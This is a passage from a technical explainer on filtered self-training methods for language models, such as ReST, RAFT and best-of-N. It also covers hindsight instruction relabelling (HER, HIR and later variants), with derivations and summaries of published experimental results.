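A language model has to reproduce $q$ one token at a time, which is harder than the formula suggests. Let $V$ be the probability that the old policy, continuing from a partial output, ends with an accepted one. Bayes' rule then gives the next-token probabilities under $q$:

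$$q(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}) = \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})\;\frac{V(x, y_{\le t})}{V(x, y_{<t})}$$

Filtering doubles the probability of a token that raises the chance that the output will be accepted from 30% to 60%. A policy that fit the filtered data perfectly would have to learn how promising every partial output is, which is what PPO's value network estimates.

### Keeping the best of N

RAFT keeps the best of $K$ samples for each prompt. A perfect fit to this data copies best-of-N sampling, the practice of drawing $N$ outputs and returning the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive its exact distribution for the case where no two outputs share a score. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a single sample scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower.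 Then

$$\pi^{(N)}(y\mid x) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$$

The winner is $y$ when all $N$ samples score no higher than $y$ but not all of them score lower. In the example with $N = 4$, $y_2$ wins with probability $0.8^4 - 0.5^4 = 0.35$. The four answers get probabilities of 0.06, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.19, which gives a mean reward of 0.70 and a divergence of 0.57 nats. The reward is higher and the divergence lower than with the 0.4 threshold.

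Beirami and colleagues prove that $\log N - (N-1)/N$ is only an upper bound on the divergence of best-of-N, though many papers give it as the exact value. For $N = 4$ the formula gives 0.64, close to the true 0.57, but it can be far off. If a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.6 at $N = 100$ and keeps growing with $N$. The formula is accurate when each output is so improbable that the $N$ samples are unlikely to contain a repeat, which is more plausible for long answers than for short ones.

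The same distribution gives another reason to run RAFT for many rounds with a moderate $K$. If the model fits the best of $K$ samples perfectly, one output from the new model is as good as the best of $K$ from the old one, and a second round yields the best of $K^2$. Two rounds with four samples each therefore match the best of 16, which has a mean reward of 0.90 in the example, using only eight samples per prompt.

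### Expectation-maximisation

Singh and colleagues reach the restricted distribution by a different route. They define a yes-or-no variable $O$, where $O = 1$ means that an output is good, and set its probability by a non-negative function $f$ that never decreases as the reward rises:

$$P(O=1\mid x,y) \propto f(r(x,y))$$

The aim is to maximise the log-probability that the policy produces a good output, $\log \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,P(O=1\mid x,y)$. Nobody can compute this sum, because it runs over every possible text. But for any distribution $q$ over outputs, Jensen's inequality gives a lower bound that is easier to work with:

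$$\log P(O=1\mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\log P(O=1\mid x,y)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

Expectation-maximisation raises this bound in two alternating steps:

1. **E-step.** Hold the policy fixed and choose the best $q$, which is proportional to $f(r(x,y))\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)$. In practice this means sampling from the policy and weighting or filtering the samples.
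2. **M-step.** Hold $q$ fixed and choose the policy that minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. In practice this is supervised fine-tuning on the weighted samples.

Neither the E-step nor the M-step can lower the bound. With a verifier and $f(r) = r$, the E-step gives exactly the restricted distribution. Setting $f(r) = e^r$ gives reward-weighted regression, an older method from robot control. Setting $f$ to the indicator for $r > \tau$ gives ReST's Improve step.

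The guarantee of steady improvement assumes that $f$ is fixed. Raising ReST's threshold changes $f$, so each Improve step optimizes a slightly different objective from the one before. The guarantee also assumes an exact M-step, so ReST-EM's loss of accuracy in the second round on APPS doesn't contradict it.

### The link to policy gradients

Reinforcement learning methods such as PPO and GRPO follow estimates of a policy gradient, the direction in weight space that raises the expected reward fastest:

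$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Leaving the human-written examples aside, a ReST training step moves the weights along

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\mathbb{1}[R(x,y)>\tau]\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Gulcehre and colleagues point out that ReST is similar to policy gradient methods at the start of training, when $\pi_\theta$ is still close to the policy that produced the samples. ReST's step is then a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for samples that pass the filter and 0 for those that fail.

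Filtered training never directly lowers the probability of a rejected output, while GRPO gives such outputs a negative advantage. On average, this makes no difference to the first step. The expected value of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ under the policy's own samples is zero, so subtracting a constant from every reward changes only the step's noise. The two methods diverge once the policy has moved and ReST's stored samples are out of date.

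Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, describe what training on the old samples optimises: a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) sets out the proof. It writes the new policy's pass rate as an average over the old policy's samples, each weighted by the ratio $u = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$, and then applies the inequality $u \ge 1 + \log u$:

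$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\,\mathbb{1}[y\in A]\right] \;\ge\; p\left(1 + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Apart from constants, the right-hand side is the supervised objective on the filtered data. The two sides are equal when the policies are the same, and the gap between them widens as the policies diverge. In the example, a threshold of 0.7 gives $p = 0.2$. A perfect fit raises the true pass rate to 1, but the bound only guarantees 0.52. For a prompt with an initial pass rate of 0.05, it guarantees 0.20.

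Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by multiplying each example's loss by the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$, so that accepted outputs count for more if the policy has become more likely to produce them. They keep this weight between 0.2 and 1.8, according to *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), and report results competitive with more advanced reinforcement learning algorithms. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) found a smaller benefit. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and rejection-sampled data, the average score over five mathematics benchmarks was 30.28 with plain fine-tuning and 31.86 with this weighting. That paper proposes a competing method, so its test isn't impartial, but a loose bound is not the main limit on filtered training in its set-up.

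Removing the negative examples leaves a loss that only raises the probabilities of samples. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that this objective is bounded above, whereas training on old samples with negative rewards can ruin the model. However, the policy also stays closer to the one that produced the data, which limits how much it can improve before it needs new samples.

### What a second round can add

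If the scorer is a verifier and the model has perfectly fitted the accepted outputs for a prompt, its pass rate on that prompt is now 1. Filtering its new samples removes nothing, and $-\log 1 = 0$, so a second round does not change the distribution.

Exponential reward weighting behaves differently. Each round multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, so after $k$ rounds

$$\pi_k(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

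This is the RLHF optimum with a penalty of $\beta/k$. In the four-answer example, one round at $\beta = 0.345$ gives a mean reward of 0.64 at a divergence of 0.33 nats from the original model, and a second round gives 0.82 at 1.08 nats. If a developer penalises divergence only from the previous round's model, the model will therefore drift further from the original with every round.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for image generators. In its model, users see $K$ images and pick one with probability proportional to $e^r$, and the next generator trains on the picks. As $K$ grows, the distribution after $t$ rounds approaches the RLHF optimum with $\beta = 1/t$. The paper also proves that, if the initial model gives the highest-scoring outputs some probability, the distribution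 converges over endless rounds to the initial distribution restricted to those outputs. A filter that accepts only the highest-scoring outputs produces the same target distribution in one round.

Yet ReST-EM, which used a binary verifier, kept improving on competition mathematics through its third round. These gains must come from differences between real training and the one-prompt calculation.

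A model may fit the filtered outputs imperfectly. After a round of training, a prompt's pass rate might have risen from 0.2 to 0.5 instead of 1, which leaves room for further improvement. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not close the gap between a model's accuracy with one attempt and its accuracy with many.

Filtered self-training can also generalise between prompts, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. Training on the solutions to one problem can raise the pass rate on others, including some that had no accepted sample. Suppose the model solves a problem 1% of the time. With 32 samples, it has a 28% chance of producing at least one correct solution. If it produces none, but training on other problems raises the pass rate to 5%, the chance in the next round is 81%, and the problem will probably enter the training set for the first time.

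Singh and colleagues found results consistent with this when they grouped MATH questions by how often the base model solved them. Accuracy rose in every group, but it rose most for questions that the base model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Accuracy on the easiest questions had little room to rise, and the model produced fewer correct samples for questions it solved less than 25% of the time.

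### Easy prompts dominate the kept data

Filtering changes the mix of prompts as well as the outputs. In an appendix, Gulcehre and colleagues write the filtered data as a joint distribution over prompts and outputs, in which each prompt's share is proportional to its pass rate.

With 192 samples per prompt, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.9 yields about 173 accepted outputs, and one with a pass rate of 0.05 yields about 10. If the training set held only these two prompts, 95% of it would come from the easy one, where the model has almost nothing left to learn. The easy prompt's target is only $-\log 0.9 = 0.11$ nats from the old policy, while the hard prompt's is 3.0 nats away.

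*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) gives an example in which filtering left hard problems underrepresented. The model had to apply a series of filters and operations to a range of whole numbers and give the final number. Chaudhry drew 192 samples from a 4-billion-parameter model for each of 100 problems and kept the correct ones. The 34 hard problems, which the model had solved at most once in eight earlier attempts, supplied only 595 of the 7,961 kept samples (7.5%). Five of the 100 problems supplied none.

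Pooling all the accepted samples and weighting them equally gives more total weight to prompts with more accepted samples. Exact expectation-maximisation avoids this imbalance because $q$ sums to one for each prompt, so every prompt with an accepted output carries the same total weight. At the start of training, equal weight per sample raises the average pass rate, while equal weight per prompt raises the average logarithm of the pass rate. On the logarithmic scale, an increase from 0.05 to 0.10 counts as much as one from 0.45 to 0.90.

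ReST-EM keeps at most ten solutions per problem, which moves the data towards equal weight per prompt. With 192 samples each, the two prompts above would contribute ten and about nine examples. With 32 samples each, as for ReST-EM on MATH, they would contribute ten and fewer than two, so a cap works best when each prompt is sampled many times.

Chaudhry also dropped every problem that the model had solved in all or none of its eight earlier attempts. Test accuracy was 66.9%, compared with 69.6% with the full set. Re-running an evaluation on a different machine moved scores by up to 2.3 points, so Chaudhry concludes only that the selection didn't help. The selection removed 20 of the 34 hard problems but only 7 of the 33 easy ones, and the remaining problems still contributed in proportion to their pass rates.

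### Loss of variety

Filtering doesn't have to make a model repetitive. A model that fits the filtered data perfectly keeps the relative frequencies of the accepted outputs, so if a verifier accepts five different correct solutions, the model still produces all five in the same proportions to one another. Variety can even increase when the filter removes one very common wrong answer.

The distribution of outputs narrows when the scorer makes fine distinctions and the threshold keeps rising. In the four-answer example, a threshold of 0.9 leaves a single answer. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the variance of the reward goes to zero if curation is repeated forever, and that each round's guaranteed gain is proportional to the remaining variance. Improvement therefore reduces the differences between outputs that further improvement depends on.

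Finite samples cause a further loss, even with a verifier that treats all correct solutions alike. A correct solution with a probability of 1% has a 72% chance of being absent from 32 samples. If it is absent, a model that fits the sample perfectly will never produce it, so later rounds cannot recover it. Chance alone can therefore lead common solutions to displace rare ones. Real models generalise beyond the sample, so the loss is less absolute.

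The usual KL divergence is a poor measure of lost variety because it averages over the new policy's outputs. The divergence in the opposite direction averages over the old policy's outputs, and it is infinite for a threshold filter if the new policy fits the filtered distribution perfectly. For best-of-N, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper bound of $N - 1 - \log N$ on this opposite divergence. At $N = 100$ the bound is 94 nats, compared with 3.6 for the usual direction. A model can therefore have a small KL penalty term even if it has almost stopped producing much of what it once could.

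Adding data from a fixed source in every round limits how far filtering shifts the model's outputs. Ferbach and colleagues show that the model then stays within a bounded divergence of the reference distribution and still earns more reward than at the start. ReST's human-written examples don't quite meet the conditions of this result, because its rising filtering threshold removes many of them.

The protection also depends on who chooses the outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports experiments with small images in ten classes. Under honest curation, the generator produced more and more aeroplanes, the class with the highest reward. When an adversary corrupted a fifth of the preference pairs, mixing in a limited amount of real data didn't prevent the harm. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues,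 2026) assumes that users' tastes shift towards what the model shows them. Training only on curated outputs then leads to a single dominant output, determined by small initial advantages. With a large enough share of reference data, the system settles at the same equilibrium wherever it starts.

These results concern repeated training on the outputs users pick, and most come from theory or small image models. A developer who runs two or three rounds with a fixed verifier is far from the limit of repeated training. The results apply more directly when a developer keeps updating a reward model with new human ratings, as Gulcehre and colleagues suggested for ReST, and the raters grow used to the model's style.

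### Sharpening

A filter can only select from what the model already produces. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) builds a theory of self-improvement on this fact, for the case where the model judges its own outputs without an outside scorer. In this process, which the paper calls sharpening, training moves probability towards outputs that the model already rates highly. Sharpening adds no information, but it teaches the model to produce in one attempt good outputs that it would otherwise need many samples to find.

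Huang and colleagues' theorems use an output's log-probability as the model's rating of it. This rating helps only if probable outputs tend to be good. In the four-answer example, the most probable answer, $y_1$, is the worst, so squaring the old probabilities and renormalising raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.68 and lowers the mean reward from 0.42 to 0.32. But when Huang and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmark tasks, picking the most probable of 50 samples often beat greedy decoding. Fine-tuning on outputs picked this way also improved performance in the settings they tried.

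Their main result gives the number of samples that sharpening needs. It depends on a coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of one divided by the base model's probability of its best-rated output $y^*$:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

If that probability is 0.05 on every prompt, the coefficient is 20. If it is 0.9 on half of the prompts and 0.001 on the other half, the coefficient is about 500, almost entirely because of the hard half. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples from the base model and evaluates the samples needs a number of samples proportional to this coefficient. Fine-tuning on the best of $N$ samples matches that limit up to minor factors, provided the model can represent the best-of-$N$ distribution. Drawing more samples for harder prompts does better, which is possible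 because the limit assumes a fixed sampling scheme.

Reinforcement learning can avoid the dependence on coverage, but only by exploring deliberately. Huang and colleagues prove this for XPO, an online algorithm that adds a bonus for exploration, provided that the set of possible policies has a helpful structure. PPO and GRPO, as described earlier, sample from the current policy without such a bonus, so the proof doesn't cover them.

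## Hindsight instruction relabelling step by step

Hindsight relabelling also trains on the failed samples that a filter discards. The technique comes from robotics, where Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues used it to train a simulated robot arm (*Hindsight Experience Replay*, 2017).

### From a missed goal to a reached one

Andrychowicz and colleagues explain the idea with a hockey shot that misses the net on the right. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learns almost nothing from it except that the shot failed. But the same movement would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so it is an example of how to hit that spot.

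Hindsight experience replay, or HER, needs a policy that takes a goal as input along with the current state. The algorithm stores each attempt once with the original goal and again with a goal that the attempt reached. In the simplest version, that goal is wherever the attempt ended. Swapping the goal is valid because the goal affects which actions the policy chooses, but not how the environment responds to them.

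A toy problem shows how much this can matter. The policy flips one bit in a row at a time and gets a reward of −1 at every step until the row matches a random target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so random exploration practically never finds the target. A standard algorithm solved the problem for up to 13 bits, or up to 50 with HER. The simulated arm had to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box to a given point. The standard algorithm failed at all three tasks without HER and solved them almost perfectly with it.

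Substitute goals worked best when they were ones the arm reached later in the same attempt, and worst when they were drawn at random from all of training. Adding more than eight substitute goals per step made results worse, because data with the original goals became too rare.

HER assumes that, for any state, it's easy to find a goal that the state satisfies. When the task is to move a puck, that goal is the puck's position. A wrong answer to a word problem has no such obvious goal, so anyone who applies HER to text has to decide what goal to assign it.

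### Instructions as goals

Zhang and colleagues treat an instruction as the goal and the language model as the policy that pursues it:

| Goal-reaching reinforcement learning | Language model |
|---|---|
| Goal | Instruction |
| State | Question and the tokens written so far |
| Action | Next token |
| Result of an action | The same text with the new token added |

"The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers" also calls the model a "world model", since its own outputs determine the next state. But a world model has little to predict here, because the next state is always the previous text plus one token.

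*HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and Strub, 2019) had already relabelled instructions written in ordinary language, for an agent in BabyAI, a simulated environment where agents follow simple commands. When the agent failed, a second network trained on past successes wrote a command that matched what the agent had done. The agent was not a language model, so this work doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' claim that HIR is, as far as they know, the first use of hindsight relabelling on language models.

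HER passes its relabelled attempts to a reinforcement learning algorithm with a value network, while HIR uses supervised fine-tuning. HER also keeps each failed attempt with its original goal and a reward of −1, whereas HIR replaces the original instruction.

### The two phases

HIR alternates between sampling and training:

1. **Sample.** Put the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem" before each question and sample outputs at a temperature of 1. Store the instruction $p$, the question $q$ and the output $o$.
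2. **Relabel.** Compare the final answer with the known one. If it is right, keep the instruction. If it is wrong, change the instruction to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem".
3. **Train.** Fine-tune the model to produce each output from its question and its new instruction $p^*$.
4. **Return to step 1** with the updated model.

Zhang and colleagues used four online samples per iteration and ten training epochs. At test time the model gets no feedback.

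One of their test questions lists nine objects, six of them fruit and three of them musical instruments, and asks how many are fruit. Suppose the model answers 9 because it has counted everything:

| Training pair | Instruction | Output | Does the output satisfy the instruction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Generate a correct answer to this problem | 9 | No |
| Relabelled by HIR | Generate a wrong answer to this problem | 9 | Yes |
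| With a descriptive label | Count all the objects in the list | 9 | Yes |

Only the second row shows HIR. The third row shows a hypothetical label that follows HER more closely. For the hockey shot, HER's label is where the puck went, whereas HIR's equivalent would be "miss the net".

Learning the right answer to a question gives much more information than learning that one answer is wrong. If a question has five equally plausible answers, learning the right one gives $\log_2 5 = 2.3$ bits, while ruling one out leaves four candidates and gives $\log_2(5/4) = 0.32$ bits. With 100 equally plausible answers, the figures are 6.6 bits and 0.014. A "wrong answer" label can therefore be informative on a multiple-choice question, but it gives very little information on an open one. A descriptive label, which a person or a program has to write, provides a complete, correct example of a different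 task. How much that example helps with counting fruit depends on how well the model generalises from one kind of counting to another.

### Partial outputs, contrast and entropy

Three further components go into HIR's training phase. The first imitates the way HER relabels every step of an attempt. Zhang and colleagues cut each output at a random point $i$, put the tokens before the cut into the input, and train only on the rest:

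$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{supervise}} = -\sum_{t=i}^{L} \log \pi_\theta(e_t \mid p^*, q, e_{<t})$$

Here $e_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $L$ is the last position. The instruction $p^*$ is meant to describe the part after the cut, which would give denser feedback if a scorer could judge each part separately. The experiments check only the final answer, though, so every cut of an output gets the same label, and the cut changes only the weight on each token. With ten tokens and a uniformly random cut, the last token is always a training target and the first is a target only one time in ten.

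The contrastive loss is there to stop the model giving the same output whatever the instruction. For a batch of $n$ examples, let $P_{ik}$ be the log-probability of output $i$ given the question and instruction of example $k$. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{\exp(P_{ik})\big|_{k=i}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} \exp(P_{ik})}$$

The loss is low when each output is much more probable under its own prompt than under the others. In a batch of two, an output with a probability of 0.3 under its own prompt and 0.1 under the other contributes 0.29, and an output that is equally probable under both contributes 0.69. Unlike the supervised loss, this loss directly lowers the probability of each output under the other prompts. But those prompts mostly contain different questions, so the model can reduce much of the loss by telling questions apart, without using the instruction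 to give a correct or wrong answer.

The third component is an entropy term, the sum of $P \log P$ over the model's output probabilities $P$. Minimising it spreads probability over more outputs, which keeps the samples varied in later rounds. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{supervise}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}}$$

with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.001$ in the experiments. Zhang and colleagues also used label smoothing, which trains the model to leave some probability, here set by a factor of 0.2, for tokens other than the one in the example.

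### Conditioning on "correct" has the same target as filtering

Suppose first that the model can fit the relabelled data perfectly, and consider only the supervised loss. Let $\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)$ be the policy that produced the samples, $A$ the set of correct outputs and $p$ the pass rate, as before. An output carries the label "correct" exactly when it is in $A$. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of outputs that carry this label is

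$$\pi(y\mid x,\text{correct}) = \frac{P(\text{correct}\mid x,y)\;\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}{P(\text{correct}\mid x)} = \frac{\mathbb{1}[y\in A]\;\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}{p}$$

This is the distribution $q$ that filtering is meant to produce. In the four-answer example above, if the two best answers count as correct, the model asked for a correct answer would give them with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, the same as after filtering at a threshold of 0.7. Asked for a wrong answer, it would give the other two with probabilities 0.625 and 0.375. Nobody asks for wrong answers at test time, so the failures have no effect on the result.

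Any advantage of HIR over filtering must therefore come from what a model that can't fit the data perfectly learns from the failures. One plausible reason they would help is that the model uses the same weights to follow both instructions. To reliably pick a wrong option out of three, it has to recognise the right one well enough to avoid it, and that ability should also help when the instruction asks for the right one. With five options, the model has less need to recognise the right one, since a random guess is wrong 80% of the time.

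Shared weights can also do harm. If the model's outputs don't depend on the instruction at all, it can at best fit the right and wrong outputs together, in the proportions it sampled them. That mixture is the old policy, so training brings no improvement. Filtering avoids this problem because the wrong outputs never enter the training set. HIR's result can therefore range from the old policy to the filtered distribution, or be better than what filtering achieves in practice if the failures help the model generalise.

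Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) found a similar equivalence for robot control in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*. They consider two tasks, maximising the reward and minimising it, and label past behaviour with one of them according to the reward it got. If the policy was always given the maximising task when the data was collected, relabelling is equivalent to reward-weighted regression, an older method that is also a case of expectation-maximisation. HIR meets this condition because it samples only under the instruction to answer correctly.

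The guarantee can fail when a developer samples under several instructions and pools the outputs. Suppose a model knows two stories. Readers call the first funny 60% of the time and moving 40% of the time, and the second funny 40% of the time and moving 60% of the time. The model always tells the first when asked for something funny and the second when asked for something moving. The developer samples equally under both instructions and relabels each story with the reader's verdict. Of the examples labelled "funny", 60% are the first story and 40% the second. When asked for something funny, a model that fits these examples tells a story that readers call funny only 52% of the time, down from 60%. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that such losses can occur and that repeated rounds can make them worse, even with unlimited data. Descriptive labels are more prone to this problem than HIR's two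 labels because they turn outputs written for one request into examples for many others.

Noisy verdicts cause a milder problem even with a single instruction. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, studies filtering and conditioning on success as one operation. He proves that the exact version never lowers the success rate, but it may barely raise it. In his example, a policy chooses equally often between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. A policy that imitates the successes would choose the better option 50.5% of the time, which raises the success rate only from 50% to 50.005%. Always choosing the better option would raise it to 50.5%.

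Russo also shows that the size of the policy change reveals the size of the gain. He measures the change by the $\chi^2$ divergence, the average squared relative change in the options' probabilities:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)} - 1\right)^2$$

In the example, this and the relative gain in success are both 0.0001. A developer could in principle estimate the gain from conditioning without drawing new samples. However, most of Russo's results concern exact conditioning, and he leaves open how large models behave when trained on limited data.

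### The BIG-Bench experiment

Zhang and colleagues used 12 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, to test whether a real model learns from its failures. Ten are multiple-choice, such as working out who holds which ball after a series of swaps. The other two, counting objects and sorting words, require the model to write the answer itself. The team used 80% of each task's questions for training and 20% for testing. They trained a separate model for each task, starting from FLAN-T5-large, a Google model already trained to follow instructions.

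The feedback came only from checking final answers, without human preferences or a learned reward model, so the experiment doesn't test HIR as a replacement for RLHF. Zhang and colleagues suggest that HIR could also use a reward model's rankings. If the reward model ranks an output at about the 75th percentile, the new instruction could ask for an answer of that rank. They didn't try this, though methods such as Quark and Chain of Hindsight use graded or comparative labels.

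The trained baselines were filtering, PPO with the same answer check as its reward, and supervised fine-tuning on the known answers. Supervised fine-tuning uses more information because it supplies the right answer to every training question. These are the average test accuracies, calculated from the published scores for each task:

| Method | All 12 tasks | Object tracking with five and seven objects | Other ten tasks |
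|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.8% | 11.1% | 30.0% |
| PPO | 34.7% | 11.0% | 39.5% |
| Filtering | 56.2% | 12.8% | 64.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.1% | 15.2% | 73.9% |
| HIR | 67.7% | 51.9% | 70.8% |

HIR outperforms filtering by 11.5 points and PPO by 33.0. In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues swap the two baselines, giving margins of 11.2% over PPO and 32.6% over filtering.

HIR's lead over supervised fine-tuning comes entirely from the two harder object-tracking tasks. Random guessing would average about 17% on those tasks, and every method except HIR scored lower. The "wrong answer" labels can't have supplied missing information, since the supervised fine-tuning data already included all the right answers. HIR must have gained from some other difference in training, such as the greater variety of examples or the extra loss terms.

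It would be risky to draw strong conclusions from these two tasks. Zhang and colleagues also trained a smaller model, FLAN-T5-base, and HIR raised its average accuracy from 16.7% to 59.6%. The smaller model scored 36.8% with five objects and 68.3% with seven, although seven should be harder. The larger model scored 61.2% and 42.6%. The smaller model's 26-point lead on the hardest task is odd, and the published scores include no measure of variation between runs.

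The comparison with filtering is better evidence, because Zhang and colleagues ran filtering in the same code and with the same settings as HIR. On the ten remaining tasks, HIR was ahead on seven, tied on two and behind on one, with an average lead of 6 points. This is modest support for the view that a model can learn from failures, and it comes mostly from multiple-choice tasks, where a "wrong answer" label is most informative. On word sorting, which has many possible wrong answers, HIR and filtering both scored 3.4%, compared with 24.7% for supervised fine-tuning.

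The PPO baseline was weak, so the 33-point margin reflects this set-up more than PPO itself. The team tried 16 combinations of learning rate and KL penalty on one task and used the best for all 12. The best combination had the lowest of the four learning rates, so a still lower one might have worked better. PPO also updated only two of the model's layers. On most tasks it barely improved on the untrained model. With five objects to track, for example, both scored 15.6%. PPO could learn under some conditions, though, as its score on questions about dates rose from 35.1% to 90.5%.

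Zhang and colleagues also removed HIR's components one at a time on three tasks:

| Version | Geometric shapes | Tracking three objects | Logical deduction with three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HIR | 90.3% | 100% | 91.7% |
| Without partial outputs | 86.1% | 100% | 75.0% |
| Without the entropy term | 47.2% | 100% | 48.3% |
| Without label smoothing | 84.7% | 100% | 23.3% |
| Filtering, for comparison | 66.7% | 90.0% | 86.7% |

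Every version solved the tracking task, so it can't be used to compare the components. On logical deduction, HIR without label smoothing fell to 23.3%, below the untrained model's 33.3%. Without the entropy term, it did much worse than filtering on both of the other tasks. HIR's advantage therefore depends on components unrelated to relabelling. Zhang and colleagues did not test HIR without the contrastive loss, which is meant to make the model respond to its instruction.

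### Labels that say what the model did

Later work has moved towards more descriptive labels. *Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for training models on instructions with several constraints. The method, hindsight instruction replay (HiR), is a reinforcement learning algorithm from a different team, not a version of HIR. When an output breaks some constraints, a program deletes those constraints from the instruction, and the output gets a reward of 1 under the shortened instruction. For example, if a model is asked for a French text of under 50 words about dogs and writes 40 words about dogs in English, the new instruction no longer mentions French.

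The original pair stays in the training data with a reward of 0. The data therefore contains the same output rewarded under one instruction and unrewarded under another, and the two instructions differ only in the broken constraint. This contrast is sharper than HIR's, whose batches mostly compare different questions.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues sampled six outputs per instruction and replayed two failures. Early in training they favoured failures where the model had been unsure of its next tokens, and later those that met more of the constraints. These are averages over seven instruction-following benchmarks, calculated from the published scores:

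| Model | Before training | Reinforcement learning, all-or-nothing reward | With random failures replayed | With selected failures replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41.8% | 50.7% | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.5% | 57.5% | 60.9% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 61.2% | 65.9% | 68.0% | 69.0% |

Replaying random failures added 2 to 3.4 points, and choosing the failures well added another 1 to 1.8. Rewarding outputs for the share of constraints they met, without any replay, gained less than a point over the all-or-nothing reward. The results hold across all three models, which makes them stronger evidence for learning from failures than HIR's experiment. One weakness is that the same language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, judged the less mechanical constraints in both training and testing.

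Deleting constraints also has a limit. If the model never writes in French, no relabelled example will show it how. The replayed outputs reinforce the constraints it can already meet, so it still has to produce the missing behaviour by chance.

Most tasks don't come with a list of separate constraints, so a language model has to write the new label. *AgentHER* (2026), a method for agents that carry out tasks over many steps, does this for failed runs. It accepts a new goal only if the record of the run supports every factual claim in the goal and two language models both judge that the run achieved it, and it discards runs that don't pass. These checks guard against untrue labels, but they reintroduce much of the scoring that HIR avoids by simply comparing answers.

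*Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) directly compares the two kinds of label, although it uses them to write a knowledge base for an agent rather than to fine-tune it. Relabelling a failed run as a success at another task changes the notes it produces from what went wrong to what to do. Adding the relabelled runs raised the share of runs labelled as successes from half to about two thirds and improved the agent's success rate on every benchmark tried.

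### The case against training on bad outputs

Xu, Cai and colleagues (2023) argue in *Reasons to Reject?* that hindsight methods in general use unsatisfactory outputs as training targets, which inevitably raises the risk of producing more of them. In terms of the derivation above, they worry that the model may not attend closely enough to its label.

They tested a hindsight method with written judgments in place of HIR's two labels. The model trained on 1,317 examples, each consisting of an instruction, a response and a criticism or commendation of it, and learned to produce the response given the other two. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following:

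| Training | LLaMA 2 13B, base model | LLaMA 2 13B, chat model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 81.1% |
| Responses with the judgment in the prompt (hindsight) | 10.2% | 36.7% |
| Responses first, judgment predicted afterwards | 7.1% | 33.2% |
| Responses rewritten to address the judgment | 4.0% | 79.3% |
| Xu and colleagues' own method | 61.1% | 90.7% |

The hindsight method improved the base model slightly but made the chat model much worse. The third row helps explain why. It shows the results of training on the same good and bad responses without a judgment in the prompt to tell them apart. The chat model scored only 3.5 points lower this way than with the hindsight method, so including the judgment did almost nothing to prevent the decline. Training on improved responses lowered the chat model's score by less than 2 points.

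Neither this experiment nor the one with deleted constraints repeats HIR's tests on BIG-Bench. Xu and colleagues trained once on a fixed dataset that the model hadn't written, without HIR's repeated sampling, and they were proposing a competing method. Hindsight training did better on their other task, summarisation, where it increased both models' word overlap with the reference summaries. Still, the chat model's collapse shows that a truthful label doesn't make a bad output safe to train on, particularly when the model already writes better answers than those in the data.

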